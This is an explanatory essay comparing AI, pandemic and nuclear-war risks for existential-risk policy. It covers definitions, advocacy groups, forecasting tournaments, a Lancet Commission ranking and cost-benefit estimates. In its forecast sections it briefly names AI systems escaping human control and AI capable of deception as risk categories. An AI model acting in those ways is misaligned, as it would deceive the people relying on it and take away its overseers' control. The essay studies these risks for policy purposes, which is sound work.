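# Should existential-risk policy cover pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI?

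## What existential-risk policy covers and who argues about it

In May 2023 several hundred researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. A few signatories came from older fields, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

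Governments have had policies on epidemics and nuclear weapons for generations. Policy on the dangers of advanced AI is new, and many of the people pressing for it belong to a community that worries about human extinction in general. Groups from that community have lobbied on all three dangers, but since 2023 many have narrowed their work to AI. People disagree about whether this narrowing serves governments and the public well. Some favour a broad portfolio, which divides effort among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and sometimes other catastrophes. Others favour an AI focus, which puts all or nearly all effort into the risks from advanced AI.

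Both camps can appeal to the statement because its drafters deliberately left out nearly everything that would decide between them. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a 22-word text could unite experts who disagreed about which AI risks mattered and what to do about them, whereas a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". So the sentence contains no remedy or budget. The word "alongside" puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three, and it leaves open whether attention to AI should add to the attention the other two receive or reduce it.

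Even people who signed the extinction statement interpret it differently. The security technologist Bruce Schneier does not think AI could cause human extinction. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement, explains that he signed because it put AI in the same bucket as pandemics and nuclear weapons. He called spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". Hendrycks set a higher bar in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he credited the world with having cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and called for "the same level of effort" on future AI. Both are claims of rough parity, which doesn't settle how much to spend on each risk. A government could reach parity by raising spending on AI or by cutting something else, and if it already spends too little on pandemics, matching that figure for AI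 would repeat the mistake.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is the risk of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's potential. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten (one person, a locality or the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and they include outcomes that many people survive, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

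A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on these risks, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review. COVID-19 exceeded the threshold for deaths. The law professor John Bliss, in *Existential Advocacy* (2024), cites a World Health Organization report that the disease had killed about one person in 500, which comes to some 16 million people. All existential risks are also global catastrophic risks, but many global catastrophic risks are not existential.

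A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Suppose a war kills four billion people, most of them through famine, and the survivors take two centuries to rebuild. The death toll would be 400 times the minimum for a global catastrophe, and the war would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe because humanity recovers. The same war could instead leave the survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of candidate definitions, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists a case like this among the possibilities that a useful definition has to include, even though humanity has not gone extinct.

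Nobody could tell beforehand which of those two wars was coming, and the survivors would not know for a long time afterwards. Greaves raises the same difficulty about a dictatorship that looks permanent but might not be. She tentatively prefers to define existential catastrophe by how much expected value an event destroys, so that an event can be classified before its long-run outcome is known. Bostrom likewise uses the best estimate available at the time. By that standard, the first atomic test was an existential risk because some people feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. An all-out war between the United States and Russia also qualifies, because nobody can be sure that humanity would recover. Bostrom does not count a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk.

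How much weight to give recovery is a moral question as well as a factual one. The entry *Derek Parfit* on an effective altruism forum summarises the philosopher's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents every later generation from existing. Most people think the reverse. Someone who agrees with Parfit will rank dangers by how likely they are to end humanity, which tends to put AI first. The philosopher Toby Ord, as Bliss reports, estimates that AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who mainly counts the people now alive has less reason to rank AI so far above other dangers.

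Parfit's ranking is contestable. Greaves notes that it follows easily if the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly on views that count only what is better or worse for particular people. A legislator voting on an arms-control treaty can ignore this dispute, since a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely lowers both kinds of risk. The dispute is harder to ignore for anyone who has to choose whether to prioritize the risk from nuclear war or from AI.

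### Government, advocacy group, donor

People often conflate what a government should cover, what one advocacy group should cover, and what a donor should fund. The answers differ because governments, advocacy groups and donors have different duties and resources.

A government is responsible for everyone in the country and has separate ministries for health, defence and technology, so it can hardly decline to have a pandemic policy on the grounds that AI is worse. It has to decide how to divide its policy attention, meaning laws, budgets, offices and legislators' time. Legislators' time may be the scarcest of these. One advocate told Bliss that lawmakers who hear about existential risk often ask how they can think about it with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat".

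An advocacy group might have a dozen staff, a reputation in one field and good contacts on two or three committees. Its choice of risks to work on depends on what its staff know and what other groups are already doing. It does not need to produce a balanced national programme.

For a donor deciding where the next grant goes, neglectedness (how little effort a problem receives relative to its size) matters a great deal, because extra money usually achieves more where less is being spent. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a fund for global catastrophic risks. It weighs factors including counterfactual impact (what the grant changes compared with what would have happened anyway), funding gaps and short-lived openings in policy. A donor with those criteria could fund nuclear work one year because another funder had withdrawn, and AI work the next, without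 changing its view of which danger is larger. Some grants also cover more than one risk, such as one the fund listed in October 2026 for a series of dialogues on the nuclear risks that AI creates.

One can therefore hold that government policy should cover AI, pandemics and nuclear war while a single advocacy group should cover only one of them. For example, a country might have three advocacy groups of six people each. If every group splits its staff evenly among the three dangers, each danger has six people working on it in pairs at three different offices. If each group instead takes one danger, each danger still has six people, but they work as one team and have time to learn one body of law and get to know the officials who apply it. The government hears about all three dangers either way, and it probably gets better advice from the specialists.

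That argument depends on some assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about whether they hold. It fails if all three groups choose AI, since that gives AI all eighteen advocates and leaves the other dangers with no advocates. (In reality the other dangers do have advocates, since arms-control associations and schools of public health were lobbying long before anyone used the phrase "existential risk".) The argument weakens if the groups compete for the same hour of a senator's time. One problem can then lose attention or money because another has gained it, which is called crowding out, and a specialist has little reason to mention this. The argument also overlooks useful measures that no specialist asks for. A national assessment that compares all the worst dangers helps with each of them a little, so a group that works on only one may never make it a top priority.

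Covering several risks can also benefit the group that does it. In *Conclusion*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, three staff members of the Global Challenges Foundation, describe the "bird's eye view" across issues and political processes as a main privilege of working somewhere that covers many global risks. They are describing their own employer, but it is plausible that someone who follows both arms control and AI will notice a weak point in one field that specialists in the other have already learned to fix.

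### The organisations

Bliss traces the existential-risk movement to an academic community based in Oxford that has studied threats from new technology for about two decades. Dozens of non-profits grew out of that community's concerns, but the movement entered law and politics only in the couple of years before 2024. Bliss interviewed 53 people and spent time inside one organisation, the Legal Priorities Project. The advocates there used formal procedures to pick the goals and strategies with the greatest impact and to try to correct for their own biases. They regarded AI as the leading source of existential risk. A movement that chooses its causes this way could be expected to concentrate on one cause once it ranks that cause above the others, whereas most social movements begin with a cause and would find it much harder to switch.

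The organisations that now try to influence governments fall into three types, though the edges blur.

Some organisations work on several named risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, researches and advises on extreme risks from AI, extreme biological risks and how government manages risk in general, according to Founders Pledge's profile, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The think tank's *Policy proposals* gives each area its own objective. The objective for biosecurity (measures against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms) covers the full range of biological threats.

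Other organizations focus on one risk. The Center for AI Safety describes its mission as reducing societal-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and building the field. Its best-known statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war, but the center's mission covers them only where AI is involved.

A smaller number promote all-hazards policy, which prepares for many kinds of disaster through shared assessments, offices and capacities. Global Shield, an international advocacy organisation, asks governments to adopt such policies. Founders Pledge helped to launch it with a grant of $550,000, and in September 2024 it held a policy summit on global catastrophic risk. Unlike a think tank with an AI team and a biosecurity team, an all-hazards group wants systems that would also work for dangers nobody has identified. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience does some all-hazards work too, as part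 of its research on risk management.

Some researchers also take an all-hazards approach. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, describes a field that analyses supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced AI as one class of problem, partly because one disaster can set off another. It also calls for collaboration, arguing that these risks remain largely outside mainstream public health. If that is right, a policy that covers all these risks may still leave the relevant professions working separately.

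### Forms of influence in the United States and Britain

In the United States, an organisation's legal form determines much of what it can do. The most common form is the research charity, called a 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may make up only a limited part of its work. Lobbying here means only urging legislators, or urging the public to urge them, to support or oppose particular legislation, so explaining to a congressional office how an engineered pandemic might start does not count. A charity that opts for a fixed spending test may use 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year for lobbying, and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million in all. Private foundations, through which many large donors give, face a penalty tax if they lobby or earmark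 a grant for lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) non-profit can make lobbying its main activity. It may also take some part in elections, as long as this is not its primary purpose. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Many organisations run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund for its lobbying.

A political action committee (PAC) raises money to influence elections. An established PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election and accept up to $5,000 a year from any one person. A "super PAC" may raise and spend without limit, on advertising for example, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. PACs are an awkward fit for a narrow cause, because a candidate elected with help from a PAC focused only on AI will also vote on vaccine budgets and missile programmes.

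These rules make research and education the easiest things to fund, and donors interested in AI risk long spent their money on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the previous decade wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money helped produce trained people who found jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. More recently, some groups have turned to the public. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, described to the newspaper a "massive awareness gap" and a need to reach people through the online creators they already watch.

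Britain has no close equivalent of the PAC. In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if the change furthers its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or back a party. Groups that want more freedom form ordinary non-profit companies, and they must notify the Electoral Commission if they spend more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning before a general election. Consultants who lobby ministers for paying clients must register, but an organisation's own staff don't have to. Groups do much of their work less publicly, by answering government consultations, giving evidence to select committees and helping to run all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject.

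## How large the three risks are thought to be

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates that AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord put the chance over the next century at about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural pandemics.

Nuclear war ranks low here because Ord thinks humanity would probably recover from it, not because he thinks it especially unlikely. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the century at about 5%. Combined with his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, this implies that about one such war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

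The risk of human extinction from natural causes can be estimated from how long the species has survived. Homo sapiens has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, the odds of it surviving this long would be about one in 500 million. At 0.1% per century, the odds would be about one in seven, so the true natural risk is probably not much above 0.1% and may be far below it. There is no similar record for AI or engineered pathogens, and nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945.

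Ord started his AI estimate from what he took to be the general view among AI researchers, that machines had about a 50% chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then judged how likely humanity would be to lose control of its future if that happened. His overall estimate of 10% implies a likelihood of about one in five for this second step, and no data exist to check it.

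Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his AI figure is three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times larger. Which risk ranks higher depends much more on how likely superhuman AI and full-scale nuclear war would each be to cause an existential catastrophe if they happened. If someone put that chance at one in fifty for AI and one in five for nuclear war, both risks would be 1%.

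### Forecasts of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to collect such judgements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts, most of them specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of predicting events accurately up to about two years ahead. The participants made forecasts, argued over them and revised them in four stages. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so it tried out bonuses for combining persuasive explanations with accurate guesses about what other participants would predict.

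The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in its forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument, so the gap barely narrowed. The tournament's results for each danger appear below beside Ord's figures, which cover all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, and so should be somewhat higher.

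| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

AI has the highest risk estimate in every column. The experts' figure for AI is eight times the superforecasters', but both groups think AI is about five times likelier than nuclear war to kill everyone. Ord thinks AI is a hundred times likelier than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Much of the difference comes from the estimates for nuclear war. The experts' figure is more than five times Ord's, even though it covers only extinction, which is a narrower category than existential catastrophe. One commenter on the institute's announcement, who had checked the superforecasters' explanations, thought they had considered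 the right things about nuclear war but still put the risk much too high. If the commenter is right, Ord's ratio may be closer to the truth; otherwise, people who quote it are overstating how much greater the risk from AI is than the risk from nuclear war.

There is less agreement about whether pandemics or nuclear war is the greater risk. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is thirty times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and the experts also rated pandemics the greater risk, by about two to one. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than a pandemic to cause extinction.

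### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The institute also asked about catastrophes, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is at least 800 million people, far more than COVID-19 killed. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%.

Superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk but below it as a risk of catastrophe, giving nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI about 2%. Experts ranked AI higher on both, with a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe against 8% for nuclear war. A government that relies on the superforecasters' estimates would therefore rank nuclear war first if it cares mostly about people alive today, and AI first if it cares mostly about whether humanity continues.

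The reversal happens because superforecasters expect nearly all nuclear catastrophes to leave survivors. Dividing their median extinction figure by their median catastrophe figure implies that a nuclear catastrophe has about a 2% chance of causing extinction, compared with 18% for an AI catastrophe. Dividing medians is a rough method, but the gap is wide. The 2% is close to Ord's estimate of one war in fifty.

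Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill depend heavily on how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere. Soot that high would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, because rain cannot wash it out. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory had simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause severe cooling. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a target with too little to burn. Nobody can settle this dispute by experiment, because it is about how a modern city would burn after a nuclear strike.

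Even if the 5 billion figure is right, some 3 billion people would survive. So the dispute matters a great deal for how many people a nuclear war would kill, and somewhat less for whether it would cause extinction. Even after the worst famine in the published estimates, something else would have to go wrong to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, such as a collapse of civilisation so complete that the remaining groups die out one after another.

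Forecasts about AI alone sometimes use a much lower threshold of harm and a nearer date. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again.

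If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They gave 21.5% to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 16.6% to racing between developers or states. Assuming people take pragmatic precautions, they still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality, and all 24 above 5%.

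These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, mainly because the threshold is much lower. A million deaths is a tenth of the toll that Bostrom and Ćirković required for a global catastrophe, and $100 billion is a hundredth of their figure for damage and less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The 24 risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of their categories, so experts may have had the same disaster in mind when they answered different questions. The probabilities therefore shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent. If they were, a 5% chance of each would mean a 70% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, even after precautions.

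Saeri and colleagues add that their percentages are averages of what the panel believed, and that small changes in the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Their study is most useful to an official who has already decided to work on AI and wants to know where to begin. It did not cover natural pandemics, or nuclear war apart from AI, so it provides no grounds for ranking AI above either.

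### Lost years of healthy life

Health economists compare dangers differently, using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Someone who dies at 50 but could have expected to reach 80 in good health accounts for 30 DALYs. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition that economists weight at 0.2 accounts for two. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs worldwide.

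The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health used this unit in October 2026 to compare nuclear war with obesity. The commissioners chose 17 threats from hundreds of possibilities and modelled plausible best and worst futures for each from 2025 to 2100. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the difference between the two futures is the expected health loss that policy could prevent.

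| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

Most of these figures appear in Europa Press's *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). The estimates for AI and nuclear conflict allow for how unlikely the events are. Dockrill's *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) warns against adding the burdens together, because the commissioners calculated each one separately and the same person's ill health can count under several.

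The commissioners ranked the threats in a pyramid, by extinction risk as well as DALYs. They gave malicious AI and nuclear conflict with famine a tier of their own, because only these two seemed able to cause human extinction by 2100. Natural pandemics are in the next tier with obesity, smoking, air pollution and 11 other threats, each with more than a billion avoidable DALYs. The commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century. They also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made one and it is too early to quantify the danger.

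A small chance of extinction can rank below obesity on this measure. If 9 billion people died with an average of 45 healthy years ahead of them, the loss would be roughly 400 billion DALYs. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of about 4 billion DALYs, less than a third of the figure for income inequality. The chance of everyone dying would have to be nearly 6% to match obesity.

Only people who exist can lose DALYs, so the measure also leaves out the later generations that mattered most to Parfit. In the commission's projections, according to Dockrill, better schooling lowers the burden of disease partly by making people healthier and partly even by slowing population growth, since a smaller population has fewer illnesses. Counting a smaller population as a lower burden is reasonable when a health ministry is forecasting demand for hospitals, but it is a poor way to judge how bad human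 extinction would be.

Expected DALYs also don't show how the harm is distributed. The commissioners estimate that action to prevent nuclear conflict could avert 133 million deaths by 2100. A 1.4% chance of a war that kills 9.5 billion people would produce roughly that number, and so would a 14% chance of a war that kills 950 million. Because the average is the same in both cases, it can't reflect the view that the first is much worse.

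The pandemic entry in the commission's pyramid covers only natural outbreaks, and engineered ones have no separate entry. The commissioners count AI-designed plagues under malicious AI. According to Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, they also put loss of control there, even though an AI system that escapes human control need not involve a malicious person. Ord lists engineered pandemics separately and gives them a higher estimate than nuclear war. The pyramid therefore shows that experts think natural pandemics are very unlikely to end humanity, and Ord agrees. It doesn't show that biosecurity matters less than AI policy, because the AI entry includes some of the worst biological dangers.

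### How reliable the comparisons are

*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Lancet Commission took its extinction odds from the tournament, where superforecasters gave 0.4% for AI and AI specialists gave 3%. Cribb gives 10% for AI, but the tournament's published figures support Anderson. The Commission's report came out in late 2026, but the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

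More recent forecasts would help, but even they could not be based on how often human extinction has happened. An actuary can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but nobody would be left to record the first human extinction. Our survival so far also does little to show whether a forecast of 0.4% or 3% is more accurate, because both forecasters would expect humanity to survive any given day.

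The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases, as insurers do, nor a good physical model, as astronomers do for asteroids. They also doubt that skill at predicting elections or prices carries over to an unprecedented event. Their criticism applies less to nuclear war, because there is a record of near misses. The Lancet commissioners counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. That record is some evidence about the chance of a war starting, but little evidence about whether anybody would survive it.

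Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to distrust small differences between the figures, but it is hard to accept in full. A government that ignores the figures must still decide how many officials to assign to each danger, and it will then rely on somebody's estimate, probably an unstated one.

The wording of a question can also affect the estimates. The institute also surveyed members of the public, and those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One reader of the results asked whether the high figures for AI were a side effect of asking for percentages. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The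 reader replied that even a much weaker effect could lower the estimates a thousandfold. The institute began a project on how to forecast very low probabilities, which researchers have barely studied.

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has promoted concern about existential risk for years, so this probably raised the experts' estimates. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who remained were an even more unusual group. Superforecasters may err in the other direction, because they earned their reputation on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often right. One participant thought experts rated the risks too high and superforecasters rated them too low.

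A survey of a wider group also produced a higher figure for AI than the superforecasters gave. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That outcome is broader than extinction, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Still, most of these researchers were not specialists in existential risk, and their median was higher than that of the tournament's experts.

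Personal bias probably distorts the size of the estimates more than their ranking. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war. A panel with many pessimists will therefore produce higher figures for all three, which may be why experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about each risk but only slightly about the ratio of AI to nuclear war. The forecasts give stronger support to the claim that AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction than to the claim that AI has a 3% chance of doing so.

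By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not underestimating technology in general.

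The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and anyone whose low figure depended on AI developing slowly should certainly raise it. Other sceptics expected capable AI but thought people would keep it under control, so AI winning a mathematics medal gives them little reason to change their estimates. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. It also found that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. They disagreed mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, so evidence from the next few years may not settle the question.

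Some people who build AI give much higher figures than the tournament's experts did. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. That is more than three times the experts' figure for the whole century. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Elon Musk has put the chance of annihilation at 20%. These people know the technology better than most forecasters. But they are individuals whose remarks made news, so they don't represent the industry. None of them was comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

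More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Another is how many international public health emergencies will have killed at least 10,000 people each. Both groups expected about two by 2030, so for pandemics, at least, forecasters will have real outbreaks to check their estimates against.

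## How much to spend when several catastrophes are possible

To decide how much to spend on each danger, a government needs a value for the lives at risk and an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the danger, as well as a ranking of the dangers. Economists have plenty of data on the value of lives but very little on how much spending would reduce these dangers. Their answers about how much to spend also change when they consider several catastrophes together instead of one at a time.

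### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many advocates of spending more on extinction risks are longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. One of their main arguments, like Parfit's, is that extinction would prevent later generations from existing. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, advise against basing government policy on this argument. Many voters reject its premise, and a government that accepted it could justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in risk. Such a government might, for example, cut Social Security to pay for underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation, and it would lose the support of most of its citizens.

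Instead, they propose the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution, because it doesn't require a view about the far future. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than Bostrom and Ćirković's 10 million. They use Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, they use his 5% estimate instead of 0.1% because they also count wars from which humanity recovers.

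If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so each American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley put this at roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

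Several of these steps are open to dispute. The next decade may be safer than later ones, because AI and engineered pathogens may become most dangerous after it. The nuclear figure assumes that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, which depends on contested estimates of soot and famine. Shulman expects a nuclear winter to be milder than in some published estimates, but both authors still expect billions of deaths. In the other direction, the 3% for engineered pandemics leaves out any that would kill billions without ending civilisation.

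Shulman and Thornley next price a package of measures for the United States over ten years.

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Prototype vaccines, protective equipment and other items in the Biden administration's 2023 biodefence budget | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
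| Nuclear risk reduction, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, and they allow for $400 billion. Biological measures account for 94% of the listed costs and AI for only 3%, although AI has the highest risk estimate. A network of wastewater laboratories needs equipment and staff in every region, whereas research grants and diplomacy are cheap. Adding the nuclear and AI measures to the biological ones raises the bill by about 7%, so a government that has decided to pay for biosecurity has little need to choose between nuclear and AI measures.

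To value the benefits, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is about the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and its main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

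If the package lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount that benefit by 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who were already alive in 2025, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if later generations are ignored.

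The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest number here. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the available evidence and judging, without a trial or historical record to draw on, that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. With the cautious values, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so if it achieved only half of the assumed 0.1 points, its costs would exceed its benefits unless the other values were made less cautious.

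The biological measures can also be justified without forecasting unprecedented events. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and one estimate put the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion these measures cost. The margin is thin, but the $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll later passed 1.2 million. There is no comparable record of past losses from nuclear war or AI.

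### A calculation for AI alone

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value American agencies now place on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000, but it protects several decades of life. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5% to 10% of income a year.

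The response to COVID-19 suggests that such sums are not absurd. Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. But they knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows how much AI risk a given sum would remove. Removing that risk completely would be worth at most $100,000.

Jones therefore has to assume how well spending works. The baseline case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%, and further spending would achieve progressively less. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable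 risk, optimal spending falls to 7.2% of GDP a year.

Because these values are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of them. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. The 65% depends on the input ranges, which were 0% to 2% for the risk and 0% to 99% for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. It is therefore not the probability that spending at least 1% is justified. Someone who thinks the true effect of spending is probably near the bottom of its range would get a much lower figure.

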